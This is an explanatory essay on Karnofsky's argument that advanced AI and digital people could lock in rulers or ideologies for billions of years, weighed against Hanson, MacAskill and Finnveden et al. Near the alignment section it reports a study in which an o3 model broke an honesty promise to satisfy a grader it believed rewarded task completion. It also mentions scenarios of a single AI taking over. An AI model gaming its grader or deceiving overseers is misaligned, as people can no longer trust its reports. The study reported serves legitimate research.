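# Holden Karnofsky's "Weak point in 'most important century': lock-in"

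## What did Karnofsky claim about lock-in, and why did he call it a weak point?

Holden Karnofsky published *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* on his blog, Cold Takes, on 11 November 2021. The essay discusses his claim that advanced AI could lead to "lock-in", meaning societies whose main features stay the same for billions of years. The claim comes from a longer series he had been publishing since July. Karnofsky conceded that he had argued for it only thinly, and he gave further arguments for it in the essay.

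Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk according to Harvard's profile of him. He was helping to run Open Philanthropy when he wrote the series. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments.

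### The series and its vocabulary

Karnofsky argues in the series that this century could be the most important ever for humanity, most likely because of advanced AI. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that he chose the series title so people would know he was saying something crazy and should have to defend it.

In the roadmap to *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition, Karnofsky divides the thesis in two. He thinks there is a good chance that technologies developed this century will end the period in which humans as they are now do the most to shape world events. He also sees a good chance that whatever replaces them will create "highly stable civilizations" that populate the galaxy for billions of years. The second part depends on lock-in. If lock-in is possible, events this century could shape life in systematic, predictable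 ways for longer than anyone can really picture.

The argument depends on two hypothetical technologies. One is PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which Karnofsky introduced in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. PASTA is an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do everything humans now do to speed up science and technology. The supply of human minds now limits the supply of new ideas. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find ways to build more and better PASTA systems, so research could accelerate explosively.

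The other technology is digital people, which are extremely detailed computer simulations of particular people, living in virtual environments. Their owners or the digital people themselves could copy them and run them faster or slower, as with any software. Nobody knows how to make one. In *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky wrote that he would bet they will eventually be possible, at least by scanning and simulating human brains, but that he saw no good way to forecast when neuroscience would get there on its own. He thought they might arrive within decades only because something like PASTA could do the missing research. In his account, PASTA could cause an explosion of scientific progress that produces digital people, which could then lead to lock-in. He allowed that misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers never intended) could lead to lock-in instead.

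In the November essay, Karnofsky defined lock-in as a state in which key things about a society, "such as who is in power or which religions/ideologies are dominant", stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Its opposite is dynamism, where such things change over decades, centuries or millennia. Fashions, art and friendships could all still change under lock-in. Neither term fits well for a regime that lasted ten million years and then fell.

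### From July to November 2021

Karnofsky introduced lock-in on 13 July in the series' opening argument, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, a post mostly about space. He argued that a productivity explosion by 2100 could soon make spacecraft and long-lasting space settlements possible, and that whoever ran the expansion might decide who governed the settlements and what values they held, "in a way that is stable for many billions of years". He called this "value lock-in". The only mechanism he offered was in a footnote, where he imagined simulated people in virtual environments that reset themselves whenever, say, a certain religion became dominant or lost its dominance.

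Karnofsky gave the fuller version on 27 July, in a section of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. The economist Robin Hanson, who had written a book about a world of digital people, replied the same day with *Will tech help totalitarians?* He objected that a society that paid for such controls would lose to competitors that did not. A short exchange followed in the comments. Karnofsky finished the main run of posts that September and then began writing about their faults. *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, published on 28 October, discussed how complete automation must be before it transforms the world, which he considered the weakest point of all. The essay on lock-in followed two weeks later.

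### The environment that resets itself

The argument in the digital people piece starts from a contrast with ordinary history, in which regimes, ideologies and cultures come and go. Digital people need not die or physically age, and their surroundings need not wear out or run short of anything. As long as somebody keeps the server running, everything in the virtual environment could physically stay as it is.

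This shows only that permanence is possible, because people who live forever can still change their minds, quarrel and depose one another. Karnofsky also argued that an environment's designers could build it to enforce stability, and he told a short story to show how.

In the scenario, a community of digital people forms its own government, either by overpowering its previous government or with that government's consent. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals its citizens' basic rights. Karnofsky had sketched some possible rights in the FAQ. A server's owner would have to tell digital people what they were, could not significantly change their environment without their consent, and would have to stop running anyone who asked to stop existing. The rule against changing their environment without consent would have stood in the way of the scenario's next step.

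The head of the government now wants to keep themselves or a favoured ideology in power forever. They gain access to the source code, or send robots to alter the server physically, and make certain features of the environment permanent. If one of these features is about to change, the environment either blocks the action or returns to an earlier state. A reset could undo even a successful coup by returning the plotters to a time before they met, with no memory of the attempt.

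People outside the server could still destroy, hack or rebuild it. Karnofsky's answer was that after a long period of population growth and space settlement, the server might be light-years from anyone interested in interfering. This is the least secure step in the argument. It describes a late stage of history, and a regime that tried the same thing earlier, on a crowded Earth, would have neighbours who could interfere. It also makes the political assumption that a remote regime would stay uninteresting to everybody else for billions of years.

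Software in the environment can check whether a named person still holds an office, but it is much less clear how it would check whether an ideology is still dominant, or whether the meaning of its official version has slowly changed. The story doesn't explain how, though a rule written at the start would most need later interpretation when it protects an ideology.

Karnofsky offered the full reset as an illustration, not a forecast. In what is evidently his own reply under Hanson's post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he called it "an extreme case and an intuition pump", and suggested a milder design that would reset people's minds while keeping useful information such as research results. In November he made the more general point that those who want stability could use digital error correction, which means keeping multiple copies of anything important and using them to reverse any change,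 whatever its cause. On that account, the resetting world is one application of a familiar engineering technique, and an environment might restore only a few key properties while letting everything else continue.

In the July piece, Karnofsky imagined a civilization using the same tools for better purposes, such as permanently keeping dictators out of power or guaranteeing some basic human rights. A "mature" society, by which he meant one that was fair, prosperous and committed to freedom, could keep those qualities for a very long time. But he listed hasty use of lock-in among the ways to end up with a huge and dysfunctional world, and in November he called lock-in "a scary possibility by default", while granting that some kinds could be good. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said one might lock in a rule that no single person ever holds all the power, in order to prevent other kinds of lock-in.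 He did not explain who would have the right to decide that a civilization was mature enough to make anything permanent.

### What he conceded

Karnofsky opened the November essay by admitting that his main treatment of lock-in, a section in the digital people piece, was "pretty hand-wavy, not super thorough". No in-depth technical report supported it, but he linked to informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel had made while working at Open Philanthropy. He also warned readers that the new essay would not be "dramatically more thorough or convincing", and pointed them to a forthcoming book by the philosopher Will MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future*, for a longer discussion.

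The missing report on lock-in was a shortfall by the standards of the series, since many of its posts summarize longer analyses by other people. The four posts on forecasting AI condense hundreds of pages of technical reports, and Karnofsky noted that outside experts had reviewed most of the key reports he cited. From these reports he estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future) by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Neither the July posts nor the November essay contains a comparable estimate for lock-in.

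Riedel's notes could not fill that gap, and their subject was slightly different. In *Value lock-in notes*, dated 25 July 2021, two days before the digital people piece, Riedel asked whether an artificial general intelligence with stable goals could fix those goals permanently. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do almost all tasks at least as well as a human.) Karnofsky cited the notes for their argument that error correction could produce extreme stability. That argument applies to a government's rules as well as an AI's goals, but the notes concern technical feasibility. A reader could accept everything in them and still doubt that any government would gain the necessary control, keep it against rivals, or want to use it this way. Riedel had also begun a proper report at Open Philanthropy but left it unfinished. Parts of it went into a later study by Finnveden,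 Riedel and Shulman, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites as the best extended discussion of the subject.

After a few paragraphs of concession, Karnofsky spent most of the essay defending the idea that lock-in could happen. He argued that technology could weaken most of what had stopped past emperors and dictators from making their arrangements permanent. He treated competition between societies separately, as the source of change most likely to survive. He also argued that the larger thesis would mostly stand even if lock-in were impossible, so he ranked this weak point below the one about automation. He ended by saying that he was "far from confident in the thinking here", but that the possibility was serious enough to raise the stakes of the century, and that he would welcome further work on it.

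Karnofsky strikes the same balance in his one-line description of the essay in the roadmap, where he says that he "could have done more" to address how AI could lead to lock-in and that the essay adds a bit more. He was admitting to unfinished work rather than a mistake. He later added links to the November essay in both July posts, at the places where they raise lock-in, though he explains in that essay that he does not have a full case.

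Karnofsky still held the view when he spoke on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how likely lock-in would be if transformative AI arrived. Karnofsky answered "I don't know", then offered "a quarter, a third, a half, something like that", and immediately added that he was making up numbers. The figures indicate how seriously he took the idea, but they aren't based on a model.

### How readers received the essay

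Karnofsky also posted the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing as much good as possible, where he had directed readers who wanted to debate the series publicly. He had asked for further exploration of the topic, but stored copies of the forum page show no comments. The essay scored 44 points from readers' votes, compared with 222 for the forum version of *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*.

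An opening post will usually draw more readers than a late supplement about a weakness, so the gap in votes may have little to do with lock-in itself. But the forum has no record of anyone testing the defence. The substantive responses are elsewhere, in Hanson's post, written more than three months before the essay, and in the study by Finnveden and colleagues, which came after it.

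## Could technology remove the causes of social change?

Karnofsky named five causes of social change, besides competition between societies, that he thought technology could weaken or remove: ageing and death, other population changes, chaos, natural events, and the search for improvement.

### Ageing and death

Every ruler eventually dies. Rulers can pass power to children or allies, but a lot changes with each handover, and a regime that lasted for thousands of years would need many handovers. Digital people would not age, and Karnofsky thought advanced science could probably end ageing for biological people too.

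Ending ageing might change less than this suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. The report listed the published results as forthcoming, but no paper seems to have appeared. Sandberg explains his method in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). Using databases of political leaders, he fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how factors such as age change a leader's risk of losing power. He then used it to model leaders who do not age.

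The average authoritarian ruler in his data lasted about 12 years, so four more years is an increase of a third. If the yearly risk of losing power were constant, ageing would account for about a quarter of that risk. Sandberg said that few dictators die at home in bed, and that most are brought down by the powerful people around them.

Other evidence is mixed. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, found that a regime usually survives when its dictator dies in office, which also suggests that death is a weak source of change. But the economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. According to Wiblin and Harris, he put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, reports that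 the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise mainly to longer lives and better ways of holding on to power.

Sandberg's figure is an average for rulers who still faced rivals, coups and everything else on Karnofsky's list. Lock-in might need only one exceptionally durable ruler, and data on ordinary dictators are poor evidence about how long such a ruler could last. But if most dictators fall to their own associates, a ruler who wants to stay in power forever has to control those associates as well as stop ageing.

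### The other four causes

Karnofsky called generational turnover "quite a big driver of dynamism to date", because each new generation tends to bring different values and a different balance of power. If nobody died and the economy grew explosively, a region could soon hold as many people as it can support, and after that its population might hardly change.

A later argument allows for a changing population. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that most new beings will probably be AIs, and that their makers will be able to choose their preferences. A dictator could fill a country with citizens who sincerely support the regime. New generations would not bring new values, as long as the makers could reliably produce the preferences they intended.

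Karnofsky used "chaos" to mean that no government has ever been able to see and control everything in its territory. Technology has already extended governments' reach, and whoever controlled the server running a virtual environment could monitor everyone in it. Finnveden and colleagues estimated the cost of similar monitoring in the physical world. Renting eight high-end chips cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Finnveden and colleagues expected prices to fall and AI systems to far outnumber people, so assigning one AI to watch each person would use only a small fraction of the economy's capacity. Loyal AI systems could also replace the soldiers and officials whose defection makes most coups possible, which would address the threat from the associates in Sandberg's data.

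Karnofsky also suggested that powerful people could make copies of themselves to do the monitoring and enforcement. That looks less safe. Finnveden and colleagues note that humans have partly self-centred goals, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness.

Karnofsky expected advanced technology to make disruption from natural events, such as changes in climate and shortages of resources, very rare. Digital people would need few resources anyway. Even rare disasters would add up over a billion years, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a natural disaster this century will wipe out humanity or cause an unrecoverable collapse. At that rate, about a thousand such disasters would occur in a billion years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust and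 killing plants, and an AI civilization with nuclear power or stored energy could survive a few dark years. It would eventually have to leave Earth, which the Sun will make uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years.

The search for improvement is a motive, so better technology can't remove it as directly. Karnofsky argued that most governments today try to make their citizens' lives better, and that this keeps things changing. After an explosion of progress, there might be less left to improve, and some government might decide to keep things as they were. Finnveden and colleagues add that inventions change values. For example, agriculture favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. That source of change would end once people had invented everything important. But people with nothing important left to invent can still disagree about justice or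 religion, and each side may see its own victory as an improvement. This makes the search for improvement the least convincing of Karnofsky's five reasons.

### What error correction can protect

Weakening each cause of social change is not enough for lock-in, because even a small remaining rate of change adds up over a billion years. Karnofsky thought digital error correction could prevent this remaining change.

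An illustrative example shows how powerful it can be. Suppose a government stores its constitution in 15 copies. Each copy has a 1% chance of corruption every year, independently of the others. At the end of each year a program compares the copies and restores all of them to the majority version. The constitution is lost only if at least eight copies fail in the same year:

P(loss in one year) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 8 to 15, ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³

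Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 15. Over a billion years the chance of loss is about 6 in 10,000. A single copy would probably not last a century. Two more copies would make the system about 27 times safer, so reliability grows much faster than the number of copies.

An institution must also use its data without introducing errors. Finnveden and colleagues describe a simple method of running each step of a computation on several machines and passing on the most common result. A computation with w steps then needs on the order of w × log(w) steps, which is manageable even for very large w. They also link to a rough estimate that storing a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years would take about 25 times the original storage. The estimate assumes that somebody keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out machines.

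The 15 copies are safe only because they fail independently. An event that could corrupt all of them at once, with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, would happen about a thousand times in a billion years, and more copies would not help. Spreading the copies across the world protects against fires and earthquakes, but less against a deliberate attacker, who would try to corrupt a majority at once. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about threats to a dominant institution, meaning a government or coalition with uncontested military and economic power. They say some hacks might do worldwide damage only where power is very centralized.

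Error correction also can't prevent changes that come from processing information correctly. An AI system that acts in the world must learn new facts and adjust its habits of judgment. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, learning could gradually change them (value drift).

### The report Karnofsky lacked

Finnveden and colleagues first posted *AGI and Lock-in* in October 2022, eleven months after Karnofsky's essay. They assume AGI that matches humans in both ability and cost.

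They define lock-in differently from Karnofsky. They consider a feature of the long-term future locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and much less afterwards. This definition includes human extinction, as well as an event that made a long series of later changes predictable. Karnofsky's lock-in requires the rulers or the ideology to stay in place, so evidence that the future will become predictable is not necessarily evidence for his claim. Their main argument is still relevant to his claim, because it concerns institutions that keep pursuing the same goals.

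That argument has three parts. With AGI, people could preserve very detailed descriptions of values without losing any information. With enough investment, they could build AGI-based institutions that would pursue those values faithfully until something external stopped them or the values required them to stop. And if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

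The first part helps with a difficulty in Karnofsky's resetting environment, which is that it was unclear how software could tell whether an ideology had changed. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind as well as a text. The people who wrote the Bible left too little behind for anyone to ask them about a new technology. A government could preserve an AI that had studied its founders' views in detail, or a simulation of the founders' brains, and start it up whenever a hard question arose.

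This mind would have had no time to drift, but it would need to learn enough about the present to answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies, giving them the evidence in different orders, and comparing their conclusions. AI systems doing routine work could return frequently to an earlier, well-tested state. If a job required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the system doing it. Majority votes among systems with slightly different histories could remove random drift. If some argument kept making the systems disagree, a cautious institution could stop them from considering it or, in the extreme case, halt philosophy or all technological progress.

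These measures could have significant drawbacks. An institution that halted invention too early might never leave Earth. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that constantly resetting AI systems might also be a serious wrong if those systems have morally important experiences.

They call the arguments about preserving information and preventing outside disruption "solid", and those about aligning AI systems and preventing drift "somewhat less certain". They know of no credible objection to complete stability but can't show that they have found every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant society could achieve it. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

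All these judgments are about feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues only briefly discuss whether anyone would build such an institution, and they acknowledge that almost nobody might want one whose goals its founders could never change. They also give some reasons why people might. A very rich society would have the resources for a lot of stability, and its leaders might need some stability just to survive a period of extremely fast change. But a government that could preserve its ideology only by giving up philosophy and new technology might well choose not to.

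This kind of lock-in requires alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a relatively easy version of alignment would be enough, since lock-in would need only human-level AI and a dominant institution could take its time. That requirement is not yet met. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training, without safety training. It broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when they had led it to believe that its automated grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

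### Can something last forever and still change?

Hanson raised a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his August 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill had argued that AGI systems could be immortal and so could preserve their values indefinitely. Hanson replied that immortality is far from enough to preserve values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". People also change their values during their lives.

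Firms and nations are weaker examples than software. They consist of people who leave or die, so their changes may come from the turnover that Karnofsky expected technology to stop. They also can't bring back their founders to check on their successors, as the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* could. A program, however, can keep every line of its original code and still stop working because everything around it has changed. Restoring the original doesn't help with that, and a founder's mind started up after a million years would face the same problem. Hanson also doubted that an AGI's values would be stored in a separate module that learning doesn't change. Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on such a module, which is why they need so many safeguards against drift.

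One reader of their report described a case that those safeguards might miss. A civilization has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. An AI then finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilization's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that leads them to accept it. They adopt the design and end up producing something other than pleasure, even though their stored goal hasn't changed.

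Majority voting and restoring an earlier copy don't help here, because all the voters make the same mistake and the earlier copy has the flaw too. The damage is again correlated, this time in the reasoning. One of the report's authors answered that a civilization could be "unreasonably conservative" and limit nearly all its AIs to narrow jobs, with none doing anything that resembled ethics, though he thought this a bad idea. The reader doubted that technology and philosophy could be separated that much, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

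The example is strongest as an objection to locking in complicated values. A government that only wanted to keep one group in power would have far less to interpret, and could be wrong about many things without losing its purpose.

### Do open societies eventually lock in?

Even if lock-in is feasible, governments might not choose it. Karnofsky answered that societies opposed to lock-in would keep getting chances to change their minds, while a few years under a government that favoured it could put it in place indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that if the yearly chance of entering a stable state is fixed, societies should eventually end up in one.

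Suppose an open society has a 1% chance per century of becoming locked in, and that lock-in is permanent. After 100 centuries, about 37% of societies would still be open (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). After 1,000 centuries, only about 4 in 100,000 would. Karnofsky added that digital people might live much faster than humans. If they ran a thousand times faster, they would experience 100 centuries in ten calendar years.

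The argument depends on the chance of lock-in each century staying roughly constant, but an open society might learn to protect itself. If the chance started at 1% and halved every century, about 98% of societies would stay open forever. If it fell more slowly, to a half of 1% in the second century, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, every society would eventually lock in, but about 85% would still be open after a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this by saying that a society where lock-in had become permanently unlikely would already have stabilized something about itself. That is true on their definition, but it would not be lock-in in Karnofsky's sense if rulers and ideologies kept changing.

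The other assumption is that nobody escapes, but a government that tries to lock in its society may fail. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a regime would have to keep its risk of collapse below about 7 in 100 million per century. Past regimes have been far less stable. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) models how political regimes move between autocracy and democracy. In its simulations, fewer than 1% of full autocracies lasted more than 287 years, and fewer than 1% of full democracies lasted more than 1,450 years. These figures can't rule out a much more stable future, because the model reflects a world in which all the causes of social change Karnofsky lists still operated.

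A regime could build up that stability over time. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, with each period twice as long as the last. They would need 27 successful periods to pass a billion years. The regime would have about a 76% chance of lasting that long if each period had a 99% chance of success, and about a 6% chance if each had a 90% chance.

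## Would competition between societies keep the world changing?

A regime with an undying ruler, loyal AI police and perfect backups could still lose to a richer or better-armed neighbour. Hanson based his 2021 objection on this. In November Karnofsky accepted that technology seemed less likely to remove competition than any other cause of change.

### What control costs

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that rebels bring down a government when a large enough share of the people who could fight manage to coordinate. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop people from learning who else would join. It controls schools and news, plants spies, and watches its own officials even more closely. This is expensive, and foreign contact makes it harder because subjects may escape, plot with outsiders or learn that people elsewhere live better. Hanson thought many totalitarian governments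 had already lost to outside competitors in this way.

He expected new technology to help such governments less than people might assume. AI below human level could listen to everyone, but rebels could evade it by speaking indirectly. Whoever ran the computers could read digital people's surface thoughts, but rebels could still communicate through hints. Some enforcers would also be lazy, corrupt or rebellious.

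Hanson's main objection was that Karnofsky's resetting world seemed to him like an afterlife, where nothing people do affects the machinery that keeps the place running. In the economy Hanson had described in *The Age of Em*, digital people do almost all the work. They build the computers, power and cool them, and write the code, and most of them have to work most of the time to pay for their existence. A ruler who kept a large population acting out a fixed story would give up nearly everything it could produce, and would fall behind rulers whose people worked.

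Resets would harm even a society where everyone worked. In a fast-growing economy, equipment, organizations and working relationships keep changing, and workers' skills fit the current arrangements. A government that replaced its workers with copies from generations earlier would have people trained for an economy that no longer existed. Hanson agreed that technological change should nearly stop eventually, but he thought many practices and organizations would keep changing after that.

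These costs matter much more if they slow growth. Suppose control takes a tenth of a society's output every year but doesn't slow its growth. The society stays at 90% of its rival's size indefinitely, which may be enough to defend itself. If control slows growth so that the rival gains 1% a year, the rival will be 2.7 times as large after a century and about 21,000 times as large after a millennium. Resets are likely to slow growth because they destroy what people have learned, but a rule that keeps one person in office need not do so. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against a society that freezes its whole way of life than against one that fixes only who rules.

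Better AI could also reduce the cost of spies and censors. Hanson's remark about evading eavesdroppers covered only systems below human level. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's essay for Forethought, raises the possibility of citizens designed to be loyal. They would not need watching, which would eliminate most of that cost.

The order of events also matters, because Karnofsky expected something like PASTA to come before digital people. If AI systems that weren't people did the work, a government could keep an idle population in a resetting world for little more than the cost of the computing. But the ruler of that world would control almost nothing outside it and would depend on whoever controlled the AI systems that kept it running.

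### Where Hanson and Karnofsky agree

Hanson made an exception to his argument for a world government, which has no outside competitors, and for an isolated region, which could mostly ignore them if it were much easier to defend than to attack. Such places might be able to bear "crazy costs" for totalitarian control indefinitely, and he said he worried about them. The reason he gave to expect a world government was that most digital people would live crammed into one or a few big cities.

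Replying in the comments, Karnofsky listed nearly the same conditions as Hanson's exception: a world government, a small group of governments that coordinate closely, or space settlements that are easy to defend against incoming probes. He said that if enough of these held together, he would worry much more about lock-in in a world that could build resetting settlements than in one with today's technology. He asked Hanson whether that seemed unreasonable.

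The milder reset Karnofsky suggested there, which would keep research results, would cost less than starting again from nothing, but it answers only part of Hanson's objection about cost. The restored workers would have to learn to use results they didn't remember producing, and much of what makes an experienced worker productive is never written down. Karnofsky claimed more generally that virtual environments would provide many more tools than exist today "for turning momentary power into lock-in", and a partial reset is only one of them.

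Both men thought lock-in would require an end to serious outside competition, but they disagreed about how likely that was. Hanson wrote mostly about economic competition, while Karnofsky's November essay discussed military competition, in which governments of digital people could still attack each other and would negotiate under that threat. The difference matters because an unproductive regime can last a long time if nobody is willing to remove it by force. North Korea, for example, has fallen far behind South Korea economically, but the Kim family still rules it.

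Karnofsky gave three ways military competition might end. One developer of advanced AI could gain a decisive lead, the major powers could divide the galaxy by agreement, or space settlements could prove easier to defend than to attack.

### A decisive lead

Karnofsky suggested that whoever developed PASTA even a few months before anyone else might effectively gain a lead of several centuries in science and technology. The leader could then consolidate power on Earth. Since there are no signs of intelligent life elsewhere, there might be nobody left to attack it.

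For a three-month lead to equal 300 years of ordinary progress, research would have to run 1,200 times faster than it does now. If it ran ten times faster, the same lead would equal two and a half years, which rivals could probably survive. The leader would also have to keep its methods secret and turn its ideas into weapons and factories before frightened rivals attacked it.

MacAskill argues that a small lead could become decisive because growth during an intelligence explosion would keep speeding up. In a simple model of this, each country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so doubling in size doubles the rate, and one country starts 10% larger than the other. By the time the leader has grown a hundredfold, the follower has grown only tenfold, and the leader is 11 times as large. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the leader would still be only 10% larger. The model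 leaves out everything that helps followers, such as espionage, trade and copying, and any physical bottleneck that slows the leader first.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky said he expected several developers of very powerful AI to be "all hot on each other's heels". One developer could still pull far ahead, but research would have to speed up more for that to happen than if the leader had a longer head start. A one-week lead would equal 300 years of research at today's pace only if research ran more than 15,000 times faster.

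In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson wrote that MacAskill's book offered only one story that seemed remotely capable of producing a permanent takeover. In that story, known as "foom" and associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single AI quickly develops abilities far beyond those of all humanity. Hanson was sceptical of it for reasons he had given elsewhere. He added that immortality doesn't help anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. Until recently, he noted, people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete.

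*Persistent Path-Dependence*, published three years later, supports MacAskill's side with a broader route to a single dominant power. The winner can be a country or an alliance, which already has an army and an economy, so no single AI has to start small and outgrow the rest of the world. MacAskill thinks such a hegemon is "reasonably likely" to emerge in the decades after AGI. But his argument still depends on very fast, self-reinforcing growth, the part Hanson finds least believable. Nobody has seen research accelerate a thousandfold, so neither of them has a direct precedent to cite. Hanson's own scenario, in which digital people are packed into a few cities, provides a slower path to world government that doesn't require foom.

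A hegemon wouldn't have to work out how to rule permanently right away. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which each period of secure rule makes a longer one possible. He argues that rulers would have ordinary reasons to start. For example, an intelligence explosion could put biological weapons within reach of many people, and widespread surveillance would help stop people from using them. The same surveillance would help the rulers stay in office, and later they could begin to make particular laws permanent. Lock-in could happen this way without anybody having planned it, but it isn't certain. MacAskill allows that even a global dictator might later give up power or reconsider their values.

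### An agreement to divide the galaxy

Fear of losing such a race might push the major powers to negotiate first. Karnofsky imagined them dividing the galaxy and committing never to enter each other's territory, perhaps using technology to enforce the commitment. They would have to reach this deal while they were still roughly equal, because a country that expected to win outright would have less reason to share.

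MacAskill describes a treaty that would be much harder to break than ordinary ones, which governments can break when their interests change. Two countries would build all their military and police AIs and robots to uphold the treaty, so no forces would help a later government break it. Both countries might want this because it would spare them the losses of war and economic conflict.

Each country would need proof that the other had built its systems this way. MacAskill thinks future research could let people understand an AI's neural weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) well enough to check this, "in principle at least". But a country could hide some of its systems from inspectors, so they would also need to account for every factory and data centre that could produce an undeclared army.

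Distance makes enforcement even harder. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so an inspector at one edge could wait 200,000 years for an answer from the other. Enforcers would have to travel with the settlers. Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that these delays make it very hard to govern many star systems, and that every independent settlement adds another group that might cause a catastrophe. Stone is writing about the destruction of civilizations, but a treaty has a similar weakness because it would have to hold in every settlement, including ones founded millions of years after the signing.

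Even a perfect treaty would fix only the borders. Inside them, some governments might choose lock-in while others went on changing.

Hanson distrusted agreements to limit competition. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had suggested that humanity might spend centuries working out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He also considered international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, and he acknowledged the paradox that people might have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replied that any central power strong enough to enforce such agreements could itself end up fixing everyone's values. He guessed that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition.

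One of MacAskill's later proposals met a similar objection. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), he imagined the country leading in AI inviting every other country to a constitutional convention. Delegates would have a month to write rules for a world with AGI, including how to allocate resources in space, and could adopt a one-year constitution before renegotiating. He intended the short terms to buy time for reflection. A reader, Jacob Watts, pointed out that a world with constitutions that last longer and longer is gradually locking itself in. Watts added that a ruler who entrenches their own power wants the same thing throughout, while people who keep deliberating may change their minds, so it is less clear that one temporary constitution would lead to another.

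### Settlements that are easier to defend than attack

Treaties would matter less if attacking were almost never worthwhile. MacAskill uses the term "defence-dominance" for conditions in which holding territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually learned to overcome them. A lasting advantage would have to hold until no important weapons were left to invent.

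Whoever held territory at that point could keep it indefinitely. If star systems went to whoever claimed them first, the groups most powerful in the early years of settlement would control nearly everything afterwards. If governments auctioned them, the richest bidders would control nearly everything. This stage could come soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light.

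The most detailed evidence on defence concerns much larger distances. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each side uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has invented every useful technology. He concludes that the defender has a fairly strong advantage if the two sides are equally capable and equally paranoid. Millidge, an AI researcher, warns that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics.

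Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, discusses the possible weapons. Lasers powered by all the stars in a galaxy could deliver enough energy to break up the Earth in about a thousandth of a second, and the beam would arrive without warning. But by the time it landed, the information used to aim it would be five million years out of date. The attackers could hit planets and stars, which move predictably, but would almost certainly miss anything that kept changing course.

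Projectiles could steer towards such targets, but they travel more slowly than light. A projectile moving at 90% of light speed would take about 2.8 million years to arrive, while the light from its launch would take 2.5 million. The defenders would have more than 250,000 years to notice it and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. An invasion fleet would have to slow down on arrival, and its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

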